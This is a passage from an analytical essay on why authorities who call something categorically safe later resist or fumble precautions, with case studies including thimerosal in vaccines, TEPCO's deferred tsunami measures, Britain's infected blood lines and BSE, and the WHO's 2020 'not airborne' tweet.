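None of these experiments properly tests whether people react more strongly to a precaution if an authority has already told them there is nothing to fear. To test this, researchers would need to give one group a categorical declaration of safety and another a graded statement from the same authority, then show both groups the same precaution.

In 2003, Wiedemann and Schütz came closest to testing whether admitting doubt makes a later precaution less alarming. Half of their participants read an extra sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. There was no sign that the precautions had less effect on this half. The test was weak, though, because the doubt came from "some scientists" while the commission gave the same assurance in both versions, and because each combination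 of texts had only about 30 readers.

The two recent studies fit the hypothesis better. Their basic text said that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some scientific uncertainties remained. The tips that followed did not contradict this, so that may be why they caused so little worry. But these studies also differ from the early ones in the kind of precaution, the country and the decade, and any of these differences could explain the result.

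### The removal of thimerosal from childhood vaccines

In July 1999, American health authorities asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal from childhood vaccines. Thimerosal is a preservative, about half ethylmercury by weight, that manufacturers had used since the 1930s to kill bacteria, particularly in multi-dose vials. The authorities had recommended these vaccines for all children and described them as safe. A 1997 law then required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to measure the mercury in the products it regulated. *A Broken Trust* (Gross, 2009) reports that the FDA found some babies could receive up to 187.5 micrograms of ethylmercury from vaccines in their first six months.

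That exceeded one of the federal guidelines for methylmercury, a related compound that builds up in fish. Ethylmercury had no guideline, and nobody knew what dose was safe for a developing brain. Exceeding the methylmercury guideline did not mean that babies had been harmed. According to the National Academies' *Immunization Safety Review*, such limits mark levels below which experts are confident there will be no adverse effects, and exceeding them does not make injury certain.

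On 1 July the FDA wrote to manufacturers asking about their plans for thimerosal. Within days, before the FDA had their full answers, the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued a joint statement, CDC's *Thimerosal in Vaccines*. They reported no evidence of harm, and judged the danger of leaving children unvaccinated far greater than the "unknown and probably much smaller risk, if any" from the preservative. But "because any potential risk is of concern", they wanted thimerosal removed "as soon as possible". They also said babies whose mothers had tested negative for hepatitis B could have their first dose of that vaccine at two to six months instead of at birth. The Academy added that existing levels of thimerosal would not hurt children, but that reducing them would "make safe vaccines even safer".

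Each of these statements was defensible, but together they left parents to work out why anyone would hurry to remove something harmless or delay a newborn's vaccine because of it. The stated reason was also open-ended, since almost any product carries some potential risk.

Sharon Kaufman, an anthropologist who studied the controversy, told Gross that the Academy's statement "fueled public fears" instead of reassuring parents. Within months, a small group including parents had written an article proposing that autism was a form of mercury poisoning. By June 2007, the parents of nearly 5,000 autistic children had sought compensation for vaccine injury. The delay to the hepatitis B vaccine was brief, because a version without thimerosal became available by mid-September 1999. However, *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices* suggests that the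 quick reversal may have disrupted vaccination.

Critics also attacked the authorities for not going far enough. In June 2000 the authorities had said that doctors could keep using vaccines with thimerosal until replacements were in adequate supply. *Mercury in Medicine* (2003), a report by the staff of a House of Representatives subcommittee published in the Congressional Record, condemned this gradual approach. It treated the danger as real, complained that children had been exposed for two more years, and declared that no amount of mercury was appropriate in a childhood vaccine. MAFF's officials had predicted this kind of demand when they refused to change how slaughterhouses handled cattle heads.

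Later research did not support the fear that thimerosal causes autism. In 2001 an Institute of Medicine panel found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link. By 2004 it had reviewed more than 200 studies of vaccines and autism and unanimously concluded that there was no evidence that thimerosal caused autism. Other researchers found that the body gets rid of ethylmercury much faster than methylmercury. *Are thimerosal containing vaccines safe* describes a study of other effects on children's development that found only small associations, split almost evenly between better and worse results. Autism diagnoses in California also kept rising after manufacturers removed the preservative.

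### Whether the decision was a mistake

Neal Halsey, a vaccine expert at Johns Hopkins University who had pressed for the removal, told Gross that ignoring the FDA's findings was not an option. The law required the agency to publish them, so parents would have learned about the mercury, and silence would have looked like a cover-up. High doses of ethylmercury were known to damage the nervous system, but the effect of low doses on babies was uncertain. European regulators and manufacturers had reached similar conclusions that year.

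Critics think the precaution created the suspicion it was meant to prevent. Choudhury and Hughes, in *The Lingering Legacy of Thimerosal*, call it a "double-edged sword" that amplified misinformation about vaccines. Healio (2012) reports that Walter Orenstein and others involved in the decision later said they would probably not make it again, given what they had since learned. By then the Academy had endorsed keeping thimerosal in vaccines, partly because a ban would raise costs in countries that depend on multi-dose vials.

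In hindsight, the removal looks less useful than it could have looked in 1999. The haste and the wording are easier to criticise. *The process of public policy formulation* (Freed, Andreae and colleagues, 2002) warns that worry about the public's reaction can push policy-makers to act quickly when they should first weigh the risks and benefits. Here the authorities seem to have acted fast to show that they took safety seriously, but their speed suggested danger.

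It is hard to say how much of the fear came from the precaution. Jeffrey Baker, a historian of medicine, told Gross that rising autism rates, a growing number of childhood vaccines and attitudes to environmental risk had combined in "a perfect storm". In Britain, the scare was about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained thimerosal, and it began with a doctor's press conference rather than an official precaution. In 2002, one in four British parents thought the weight of evidence supported a link between that vaccine and autism. Gross reports that the same proportion of Americans believed in 2009 that vaccines cause autism. The polls asked different questions, but they suggest that fear could spread just as widely without a precaution. The thimerosal decision may have affected what Americans feared more than how many were afraid.

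Opponents of thimerosal could still use the decision long afterward. In July 2025, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered thimerosal removed from all American flu vaccines and said he was acting on guidance dating back to 1999, according to BioPharm International's *RFK Jr.'s Removal of Thimerosal from Flu Vaccines Spurs Opposing Reactions* (2025). CDC scientists had prepared a 17-page review of the evidence, which showed no harm from thimerosal in vaccines. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Influenza vaccines and thimerosal* notes that the review appeared briefly on the agency's website before it was removed.

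### Why officials avoid cheap precautions

An official who expects a precaution to alarm people has to count the cost of that alarm, which can easily exceed the cost of the precaution itself. Suppose a food industry sells £2 billion worth of a product each year, and a £1 million precaution would prevent an expected £5 million of harm. If the announcement cuts sales by 1%, the industry loses £20 million in revenue. A ministry responsible for the industry's success will be tempted to do nothing. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, similarly feared that new safety measures would worry people.

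For the country as a whole, that would usually be the wrong decision, because most people who stop buying one food buy another, so most of the £20 million goes to other producers. Alarm about a vaccine is more serious. Suppose removing a preservative spares each of a million babies a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm, preventing one expected case. If the announcement leads one parent in a thousand to refuse the vaccine, and one in a hundred of their children then becomes seriously ill, the precaution causes ten cases. Health officials therefore have a better excuse for hesitating than MAFF had.

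The experiments suggest that most precautions will worry people only slightly more, at least at first. But participants read one text and answered questions within minutes, without hearing journalists, campaigners or lawyers interpret it. An official deciding whether to act may care less about the average reaction than about the small chance of a public alarm like the one over thimerosal in vaccines.

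Greater worry is sometimes justified. If an official has called a product safe on little evidence, people may be less worried than they should be, and a precaution helps to correct that. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft also point out that people may need to feel some concern before they follow precautionary advice.

Avoiding precautions can also make the problem worse. If officials act only when they are seriously worried, the public is right to be frightened each time they act. In the example at the start, the listener's estimate rose to 34% when the reluctant agency took a precaution and only to 7% when the cautious agency took the same one. A reluctant agency could reduce this alarm by routinely taking small precautions, but the first few would still cause the stronger reaction because the public would still think of the agency as reluctant.

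## How organisations and courts make a safety statement harder to retract

The official who first calls something safe usually moves to another job within a few years, but the organisation keeps repeating the statement. Regulators grant licences that depend on it, lawyers defend it in court and new staff learn it as fact. Withdrawing it can then threaten those licences and weaken the organisation's legal defence, as well as damage somebody's reputation.

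### What TEPCO told the public

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled nearly all the safety equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactor cores melted and a large amount of radioactive material escaped. Engineers use the term "severe accident" for one that badly damages a reactor's core.

TEPCO had in effect ruled this out in 1966, when it applied for the plant's basic licence, the establishment permit. According to its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company told the government that duplicated safety equipment would reliably shut down and cool the reactor in an accident and keep radioactive material from escaping.

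TEPCO's message to the public started as a conditional safety claim, but the condition was lost by the time some employees spoke to visitors. The company's policy was to explain that nuclear power is dangerous and therefore needs controls, and it wrote a script to keep its staff consistent. It also chose not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors heard only that safety measures were in place and that nuclear power was therefore "on the whole safe". In 2001 Japan's electricity companies set out to bring a million people to see nuclear plants, and many TEPCO employees from other departments helped with the visits. After the accident, some of them said they regretted telling people that nuclear power was absolutely safe, a claim that was not in the company's written policy.

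### The upgrades TEPCO put off

Between 1994 and 2002, at the government's request, TEPCO added some equipment for severe accidents, such as vents for the reactors' containment vessels and cables that let neighbouring reactors share emergency power. It then stopped, while other countries kept adding protection. In 2002, for example, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for an attack that destroyed much of the site. In 2011, workers at Fukushima used fire engines and temporary batteries to improvise measures much like those American plants had planned.

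TEPCO also had several reasons to expect a larger tsunami than the 5.7 metres it had allowed for since 2002:

| Year | What TEPCO learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A government research body said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast, including off Fukushima | Left the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2004 | A tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear plant in Madras, India | Took no immediate measures and began a long-term review of its own pumps |
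| 2006 | A trainee worked out what higher tsunamis would do to one Fukushima reactor, and how to protect it | Did not seriously consider the proposals |
| 2008 | The company's own trial calculation gave a maximum height of 15.7 metres | Priced a sea wall at tens of billions of yen, then asked the Society in 2009 to review the assumptions |

TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010, seven months before the Fukushima disaster. The company later concluded that it might have prevented the worst of the accident by making its battery rooms watertight or preparing back-up power. Neither measure required a sea wall or an agreed estimate of tsunami height.

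### Why TEPCO held back

In October 2012 a TEPCO task force admitted to the committee monitoring the company's reform that TEPCO had feared new measures against severe accidents would make local people doubt the safety of its existing plants and help the anti-nuclear movement. The company had also worried about lawsuits and about having to shut its plants until the measures were ready (TEPCO, 2012).

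According to the fuller account that TEPCO published five months later, the engineers who designed the plant's equipment assumed that acknowledging a need for any tsunami protection would mean saying the plant was unsafe. They expected residents and regulators to demand excessive measures and to be convinced only by perfect protection. Nobody could promise that the risk was zero, so the company hesitated to tell outsiders that a larger tsunami was possible.

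That is very close to the all-or-nothing argument that van Zwanenberg and Millstone made about British beef, though it comes from a company in another country and industry. It also helps explain why the engineers considered a sea wall but not watertight battery rooms. A wall would in theory have kept all the water out, whereas protecting the batteries meant planning for a flooded plant.

TEPCO wrote all this after the accident, when it needed to sound repentant and may have preferred to admit to timidity rather than greed. But it also cites an earlier record. In November 2010, its nuclear risk committee listed severe accidents as a regulatory risk. The committee warned that the government might regulate such accidents, which could require costly equipment and changes to existing reactors, and could revive a lawsuit against a plant's permit. It did not describe the consequences of a severe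 accident. The company-wide risk committee accepted this assessment in February 2011, a month before the tsunami.

TEPCO worried about lawsuits to cancel a plant's establishment permit. Opponents of another company's Ikata plant had brought one. The electricity companies' federation, to which TEPCO belonged, strongly opposed a government plan to require measures against severe accidents, partly because of the arguments in the Ikata case. A company defending a permit has to argue that the plant is safe enough as it stands. If the government then required more protection, the plant's opponents could ask why the government had licensed the plant without that protection.

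TEPCO also had good reason to fear a shutdown. In 2002 it admitted covering up problems in its inspection records. The regulator ordered one Fukushima reactor to close for a year, and by 15 April 2003 every TEPCO reactor was shut down for checks. The president and five executives resigned. After that, managers could reasonably expect any new doubt about safety to be very expensive.

In 2003 TEPCO told the regulator that seven undersea faults near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant might be active, but it did not tell local people because it had decided there was no safety problem. In 2007 one of those faults caused an earthquake, and residents were furious to learn what the company had known. TEPCO responded by strengthening the role of a coordinator who was supposed to speak up for the community. The coordinator attended the June 2008 meeting about the 15.7-metre estimate, but TEPCO still did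 not announce the estimate. The company blames this partly on the coordinator's unclear authority.

### Whether TEPCO believed its own assurances

Fear of contradicting itself was only one of TEPCO's reasons. It also wanted to avoid the cost and the extra work, and it missed the American measures partly because its staff did not notice reports that mentioned them. Cost alone cannot explain the neglect of the battery rooms. TEPCO was willing to spend tens of billions of yen repairing cracks in reactor parts, even though the repairs did nothing for safety, because the cracks could have forced a long shutdown. Managers cared most about keeping the plants running, and making the battery rooms watertight did not help with that.

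Many people at TEPCO also seem to have sincerely thought the plants were safe. TEPCO gives as a root cause its belief that a total loss of power was so unlikely that further improvements were hardly needed. People who believe this see nothing to correct, so they have no reason to worry about the penalty for contradicting an assurance.

The official inquiries into the Fukushima disaster emphasised different causes. The government's investigation committee, reporting in July 2012, thought that the companies and the state were bound by a "safety myth" and could not see the danger as real. The parliamentary inquiry, which reported the same month, called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. Critics had described TEPCO's own first report, in June 2012, as self-justification from beginning to end. The company's later accounts look mainly at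 its internal failings.

These explanations can all be partly true, because people in a large organisation know different things. The managers who saw the 15.7-metre estimate had a reason to keep quiet, while staff who never saw it could go on believing the assurance. The staff's confidence would have made it harder for anyone to raise the subject.

### "No conclusive proof"

British governments made a similar mistake with infected blood. Civil servants' papers show how a phrase can stay in use for years without anyone checking it. In the 1970s and 1980s the National Health Service (NHS) treated people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, with concentrates made from the plasma of thousands of donors. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, and three-quarters of them have died. Around 26,800 people caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The Infected Blood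 Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood and blood products, and concludes that governments and doctors could largely have avoided them.

Civil servants write "lines to take", agreed wording for ministers to use in Parliament, letters and interviews, so that they don't confuse the public by contradicting one another. In 1983 the line on AIDS was that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products could transmit it. Lord Glenarthur, a health minister, used it in a letter of 30 August listed in the Infected Blood Inquiry's chronology. Kenneth Clarke, another health minister, repeated it in September and November, and other ministers were still using it in January 1984, according to the BBC's *Blood inquiry*.

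Nobody has established who wrote the line. The Independent reported that Clarke told the Inquiry no minister had drafted it and that "somebody, somewhere" must have decided on it. He defended it as the scientific advice of the time. But Channel 4's *NHS infected blood scandal* reports that officials already thought it "very likely to be true" that blood products could carry the disease, and that the Inquiry called the reassurance indefensible.

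Like "no evidence of harm", the line was literally true but did not tell patients whether the treatment was probably dangerous. But officials dropped it fairly quickly. On 26 March 1984, one wrote that it had stopped being a standard line some time earlier, according to another entry in the Infected Blood Inquiry's chronology.

The government's line that there was no conclusive proof did not prevent every precaution either. Clarke's September statement accompanied a leaflet discouraging people at high risk of AIDS from giving blood. A government can still act on a suspicion after saying it lacks conclusive proof, but this is harder if it has said there is no risk. Norman Fowler, then the health secretary, told the Inquiry that the line was regrettable and that ministers should have added that contamination was likely, but he doubted that this would have made a crucial difference (BBC).

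### "Best treatment available"

The second line, that people infected by the NHS had received the best treatment available at the time, lasted about twenty years. This was a claim about past conduct, not a safety declaration, but it was just as categorical, and admitting any error would have contradicted it.

The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Volume 7* traces the government's defence of its conduct to June 1989, when people with haemophilia were suing it over HIV. An official, Charles Dobson, told ministers that the government had acted as swiftly as possible on the best expert opinion. In November the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, told MPs that the patients had received the best treatment available on the medical advice of the day. The Inquiry could not find what evidence, if any, the claim was based on, and the Chief Medical Officer had given no advice to that effect.

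By November 1994 officials were also applying the line to haemophilia patients with hepatitis C, and in January 1995 a minister extended it to people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The transfusion patients had received a different treatment, often for childbirth or surgery, so even a sound judgement about clotting products would not have applied to their care. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used the same words within months.

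The wording also became more confident, although nobody had investigated whether the claim was true. In 1994 the wording was that patients "will have received" the best treatment. By November 1995 the Prime Minister was "confident" that they had, according to his briefing, and in October 1996 the health secretary wrote that there could be "no question" about it. The claim remained in use after the change of government in 1997, and officials were still offering it to ministers in 2009.

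The claim was wrong in several ways. Some patients could have had cryoprecipitate, an older and less risky treatment. The government could have stopped collecting blood in prisons or introduced better donor screening. Patients also did not receive the information they needed to decide whether the treatment was worth the risk.

John Horam, who used the line as a health minister in the 1990s, told the Inquiry that he had expected officials to have investigated it, but they were relying on the files. Each new briefing made the claim look better established, although people were only copying one unsupported assertion. This differs from being deterred by the consequences of a reversal, because most speakers had no idea that anything needed correcting.

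### A line that survived a court judgment

Officials kept repeating another claim after a judge had found it wrong. Ministers said that the NHS had begun testing donated blood for hepatitis C as soon as it could, in September 1991. Tests had existed since 1989, and several other countries had introduced them by 1990. In March 2001, in a case that infected patients brought against the National Blood Authority, Mr Justice Burton ruled that routine testing should have started earlier. The Authority conceded that testing should have begun by April 1991. Officials advised ministers not to appeal, saying the finding on testing was "not something we would wish to dispute".

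In September 2003 a government spokeswoman nevertheless told the House of Lords that there had been no test until 1991. Carol Grayson, a campaigner, wrote to her to point out the error and the judgment. Four months later officials drafted a stronger version of the claim, that testing "could not have been implemented before this time", and ministers used it for years to refuse a public inquiry. John Reid, the health secretary from 2003 to 2005, later agreed that the stronger claim was inaccurate and could not recall anyone telling him about the judgment. Caroline Flint, who signed several of the letters, had not known about it either.

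In an email from September 2006, for example, a communications official who needed a reply to calls for an inquiry wrote that a line found on the department's computer system "looks OK to use". Nobody had removed the old line when the judge ruled, so officials could still find it easily, and no one had the job of checking it.

### What the lines delayed

Campaigners were asking for payments for haemophilia patients with hepatitis C by March 1995, and the government agreed to a scheme in August 2003. The Haemophilia Society called for a public inquiry in October 1998, and the government agreed to one in July 2017. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that the government's lines influenced the refusals in both cases, but it did not estimate how much of the delay they caused.

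The lines may have come from the wish not to pay. Andy Burnham, a former health secretary, told the Inquiry that fear of financial exposure lay behind all the responses, and the Inquiry agreed. If so, ministers with more modest lines might still have refused, but they would have found it harder to say that an inquiry had nothing to find.

In one case, a minister argued for delaying a health measure to protect the government's official position. In early 1995 the government was preparing a "lookback" to trace people who might have caught hepatitis C from transfusions, so that doctors could offer them treatment. Scotland wanted to move quickly, but on 4 January Tom Sackville, a health minister in London, urged the Scottish minister to wait for the rest of the country. He wrote that going ahead separately would "seriously compromise the Government's defence" that it had acted as quickly as possible.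 Ministers had said that they were acting as fast as anyone could, and an earlier start in Scotland would have undermined that claim. London announced a lookback for the whole country a week later, so the letter probably caused little delay.

### When a precaution becomes evidence

TEPCO and the British government both worried about how a court would interpret a change of policy. How much a company should worry depends on the law, and some laws are designed to reduce this risk.

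The 2001 blood case shows that keeping quiet about a risk can increase a producer's liability. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Mr Justice Burton found that doctors knew transfused blood could carry hepatitis C but that the public did not, because nobody had properly warned them. A producer that had published the risk could have argued more convincingly that people accepted it.

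Adding a warning later is more awkward, because it can look like an admission that the product needed one all along. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this problem. If someone takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. For example, if a customer falls on a shop's broken step and the owner repairs it the next day, the customer has to prove that the owner was careless without telling the jury about the repair. The rule exists partly because careful people also make repairs after accidents, so a repair is weak evidence of fault, and partly because owners might leave the step broken if mending it could lose them the case.

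The incentive can be large. Suppose a company faces 200 claims of $1 million each over injuries from an old design, and expects to lose 30% of them. A safer design would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of future claims, so it is well worth adopting. But if juries heard about the new design, the company would expect to lose 50% of the old claims, raising its expected bill from $60 million to $100 million. This $40 million reversal cost, which Rule 407 is meant to remove, would make the company want to delay the new design until the old cases were over.

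The rule has exceptions, and a company that makes strong claims about safety is more likely to trigger them. A judge may let the jury hear about a later measure if it serves a purpose other than proving fault, such as showing that a precaution was feasible (only if the company disputes this) or impeaching a witness, which means contradicting what the witness has said. A company usually keeps the rule's protection if it tells the jury its design was reasonable, but if it says that nobody could have made the product safer, the other side may be able to introduce the safer version as evidence.

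In *Muzyka v. Remington Arms* (1985), the plaintiffs blamed the design of a Remington rifle for an accidental shooting. Remington changed the design after the accident, but the trial judge kept this from the jury, and Remington won. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because Remington's side had told the jury that the rifle was the safest on the market, and the plaintiffs should have been able to use the redesign to challenge that claim. In the example above, a similar claim could restore the $40 million that Rule 407 had removed.

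Courts generally read the impeachment exception narrowly, since nearly any defence of a product is in some tension with a later improvement. The case also depended on what Remington's side said at trial, so an old advertisement would not normally have the same effect. A company can avoid triggering the exception by having its lawyers and witnesses defend the product in more modest terms. That may be difficult if it has called the product perfectly safe for years, because the other side will ask why it stopped.

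Rule 407 also covers only injuries that happened before the new measure. If a company adds a warning in March and someone is hurt in April by a product they bought the year before, the jury can hear about the warning. Nor does the rule stop customers, journalists or foreign regulators from taking the new measure as an admission. It would have given TEPCO little help, because a lawsuit to cancel a permit depends on whether a plant is safe now, not on a past injury.

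### When an official finding overrides a jury

In the United States, a federal agency's decision that a product needs no warning can prevent a jury from deciding otherwise. The Supreme Court ruled on this in June 2026, in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Its active ingredient is glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagrees and has approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.

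John Durnell had used Roundup for two decades when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in a Missouri court. The jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had failed to warn him. A state appeals court upheld the award, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) recounts. Most lower courts had rejected Monsanto's argument that federal law blocked such claims.

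On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted that argument by seven votes to two, Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court treated the EPA's decision that Roundup's label need not mention cancer as a federal requirement. A verdict that the label should have mentioned cancer would impose a different one, so federal law blocks the claim.

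For someone in Durnell's position, the EPA's decision has much the same effect as a categorical declaration that glyphosate is safe, because no jury can now find that the label should have warned him. The decision isn't such a declaration, since an agency can think a warning unnecessary without thinking that the risk is zero. The Court did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

There is a reasonable case for the ruling. Different warnings in fifty states would confuse people, and a jury looking at one sick man is not well placed to judge whether a chemical causes cancer in a population. The ruling may even make it easier for a manufacturer to accept a new warning. If the EPA later required one, earlier users would presumably still be unable to sue over the old label, so the manufacturer would have less to lose by agreeing to change it. The sums are large. When the Court ruled,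 Monsanto was already seeking approval for a $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims, according to The Regulatory Review.

On the other hand, lawsuits put pressure on companies and regulators even when the regulator hasn't admitted a mistake, and they give injured people a reason to pay for research into harm. With that pressure reduced, correcting the label depends mainly on the EPA, which would have to reverse its own finding. A manufacturer protected by the finding has little reason to look for evidence against it. The effect could reach well beyond pesticides, because Dechert, another law firm, reads the decision as applying to similar federal laws on non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

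According to *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), the ruling blocks a claim over a missing health warning if the EPA had assessed the data and determined that the warning was not required. A company whose product turns out to cause a disease that the agency never considered would have a weaker argument for this protection.

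## Whether the declaration causes the inaction

MAFF, TEPCO and Britain's health ministers all gave firm assurances and then resisted measures that would have undercut them. The assurances may not have caused the resistance. A ministry that wants few controls on an industry has reason to call the industry's product safe and to refuse precautions, and it would have reason to refuse them even if it had never called the product safe. In that case, more careful wording would change what the ministry tells the public but not its policy.

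Both explanations can be partly true, and the simple model of reversal costs illustrates how they combine. Suppose a government's fear of damaging an industry works like a fixed cost of 3, and contradicting an earlier declaration adds another 2. With neither cost, the government acts once the expected harm passes 4. The fear alone raises that threshold to 9.3, and the declaration raises it further to 11.6, so most of the delay comes from the fear. But if the government has no industry to protect, the same declaration raises the threshold from 4 to 8. On these invented numbers, a declaration causes the most delay in an institution that would otherwise have acted early.

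### What came first in the BSE case

MAFF was refusing precautions long before ministers made their strongest claims about beef. In December 1986 it imposed strict confidentiality on its scientists about the new disease. It decided against making BSE notifiable, and in early 1988 John MacGregor turned down the slaughter scheme because of its cost and its effect on exports. The best-known declarations date from May and June 1990, so they cannot have caused these earlier decisions.

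The reluctance to regulate is older than BSE. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum processing standards for the rendering industry, because recycling slaughterhouse waste into animal feed could spread disease. Labour lost the election before it could act, and the new Conservative government withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary and too restrictive. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say it is not yet clear whether the rules would have limited the epidemic. The government could not have withdrawn them to protect an assurance about BSE, because nobody had heard of the disease in 1979.

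Comparisons within Europe also suggest that an institution's duties affect how cautious it is. Countries such as Ireland, where one body both promoted the food industry and protected consumers, took fewer precautions against BSE than countries such as Austria, where separate bodies did these jobs. The European Commission's internal market and agriculture departments handled BSE until 2000. The Commission did not ban feeding meat and bone meal to cattle across the European Union until 1994, six years after Britain did. It said it had earlier lacked the legal power to stop British exports of the feed. The European Parliament disputed this and concluded that the Commission had consistently put the internal market ahead of health.

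MAFF's later refusals are harder to explain by cost. The proposed way of handling cattle heads would have cost almost nothing, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone conclude that officials blocked it to protect the government's message. Their reading is reasonable, but the passages they quote from the official's memo don't mention any earlier assurance. Someone trying to protect the beef trade could have written the same memo even if ministers had never called beef safe.

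The minutes on mechanically recovered meat are better evidence that a public position was constraining officials. Officials worried that discussing this meat would force them to concede dangers outside the list of organs they were about to ban. That list's limits existed only because the government had set them, but it had done so in a regulation rather than a speech. Millstone and Van Zwanenberg allow for this in their later paper, where they argue that inappropriate early responses in general can limit a government's options.

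The declarations did not make MAFF unwilling to act, but they probably made it harder for MAFF to change its mind in 1990, when some of the remaining measures were cheap and the evidence of risk was growing, though the documents do not show how much harder.

### The dispute over motive

If the assurances were partly a symptom of a deeper cause, the sources disagree about what it was. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the government covertly put agricultural sales ahead of public health, while also trying to limit spending and regulation. The BSE Inquiry cleared MAFF of favouring farmers as a matter of policy and found that the government had been keen to protect people's health. It thought ministers sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The Agriculture Minister's account in Hansard (2001) adds that the previous government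 had not trusted the public to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty.

The Inquiry's view has some merit. MAFF's vets recognised in 1986 that BSE might infect people, but thought the chance acceptably small. Officials recommended the slaughter scheme in February 1988, which a ministry interested only in farmers' sales might not have done. The Inquiry also heard far more evidence than any outside researcher could.

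Sincere belief does not fully explain ministers' reassurances. In May 1988 senior government advisers attended a meeting that concluded BSE "may be transmissible to humans". Two years later a cat had died and SEAC had advised against categorically denying the risk. Ministers still called beef perfectly safe, and one said there was no risk at all. If their statements had simply reflected their beliefs, the statements should have become more cautious.

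Exports of cattle feed point more clearly to a commercial motive. Britain banned feeding ruminant protein to its own cattle in 1988 but kept selling the material abroad. Its exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Union roughly doubled, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989. The Commission asked Britain that summer to ban the exports. Britain refused, even though a ban would hardly have contradicted anything ministers had said, since they had already told British farmers not to give the material to cattle.

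Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a policy. Officials can favour producers in one decision after another without anyone adopting a policy of doing so, especially if their ministry hears from farmers every day and seldom from consumers. Cleeland's case study for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) similarly suggests that MAFF's conflicting duties were probably one reason it took the most optimistic view of the risk.

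Both accounts trace the inaction to motives that came before the declaration. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone point to a wish to protect the industry, and the Inquiry points to a belief that the danger was remote and a fear that the public would panic. A ministry with any of these motives would have resisted visible precautions even without the declaration.

### Germany's claim to be free of BSE

Germany banned British beef in 1989, and until late 2000 its ministers maintained that the country had no BSE. *BSE Crisis and Food Safety Regulation* (Beck, Kewell and Asenova, 2007) compares what happened next there with events in Britain.

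In early November 2000, as BSE spread in France and Britain, several German states asked the federal government for stronger measures. The government at first rejected the request as "blind actionism". Tests found BSE in Germany later that month, and by the end of November the government had banned animal-derived supplements in cattle feed. In December it extended the ban to all farm animals and required a test on every slaughtered animal over 30 months old. The health minister, Andrea Fischer, and the agriculture minister, Karl-Heinz Funke, resigned on 10 January 2001. The government then announced that it would slaughter 400,000 cattle to support the price of beef, but it killed far fewer.

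Beck and colleagues judge that Germany made more thorough reforms than Britain, although its outbreak was much smaller. Germany found 125 cattle with BSE in 2001, its worst year, whereas Britain had recorded 37,280 in 1992. Germany renamed its agriculture ministry to put consumer protection first and set up an office to assess risks, independent of the one that manages them.

The simple model predicts this sudden change from inaction to drastic action when a declaration collapses. Germany's declaration was also unusually easy to disprove, because a single infected cow was enough to refute "Germany has no BSE". British ministers, by contrast, could keep saying that beef was safe through more than 100,000 cases. A claim that one test can refute may delay precautions for less time, if someone does the test.

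There are other explanations. Finding BSE in German cattle raised the expected harm, which would have justified new measures even if ministers had never declared the herd free of the disease. And a government that wanted to protect its farmers would have had good reason both to restrict foreign beef and to declare its own herd free of BSE.

Beck and colleagues put more weight on politics and culture. The Green Party was in the governing coalition, and its voters wanted strict protection against health hazards. In a database of research on BSE from 1995 to 2003, 80% of the articles in German journals treated the disease as a human health problem, compared with 54% in British journals. The researchers take this as a sign that German science was more sensitive to risk, but the evidence is weak because many of the German articles appeared after Germany's own crisis had begun.

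It is also uncertain how much the false assurance had to do with the resignations. German newspapers blamed misleading statements that the country was free of BSE and delays in coordinating with the states. Some commentators and researchers thought the real reason was infighting in the coalition.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The World Health Organization (WHO) had no cattle farmers or power stations to protect, so its early statement on how COVID-19 spreads is a useful comparison. On 28 March 2020 it tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne", and added that the virus spread mainly through droplets from people who cough, sneeze or speak. Droplets soon fall to the ground, whereas aerosols are small enough to stay in a room's air after the infected person has left. Keeping a distance and wearing a cloth mask help against droplets, but aerosols also call for ventilation and closely fitting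 respirators. The tweet implied that people did not need these extra precautions, and it was as categorical as a declaration of safety, although it did not call anything safe.

Some scientists had been worried for weeks. CIDRAP reports that on 7 February Junji Cao, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the aerosol researcher Lidia Morawska he feared the authorities would miss this route of infection. A large group of experts later said that they had warned WHO and that it had taken three months to acknowledge their concerns.

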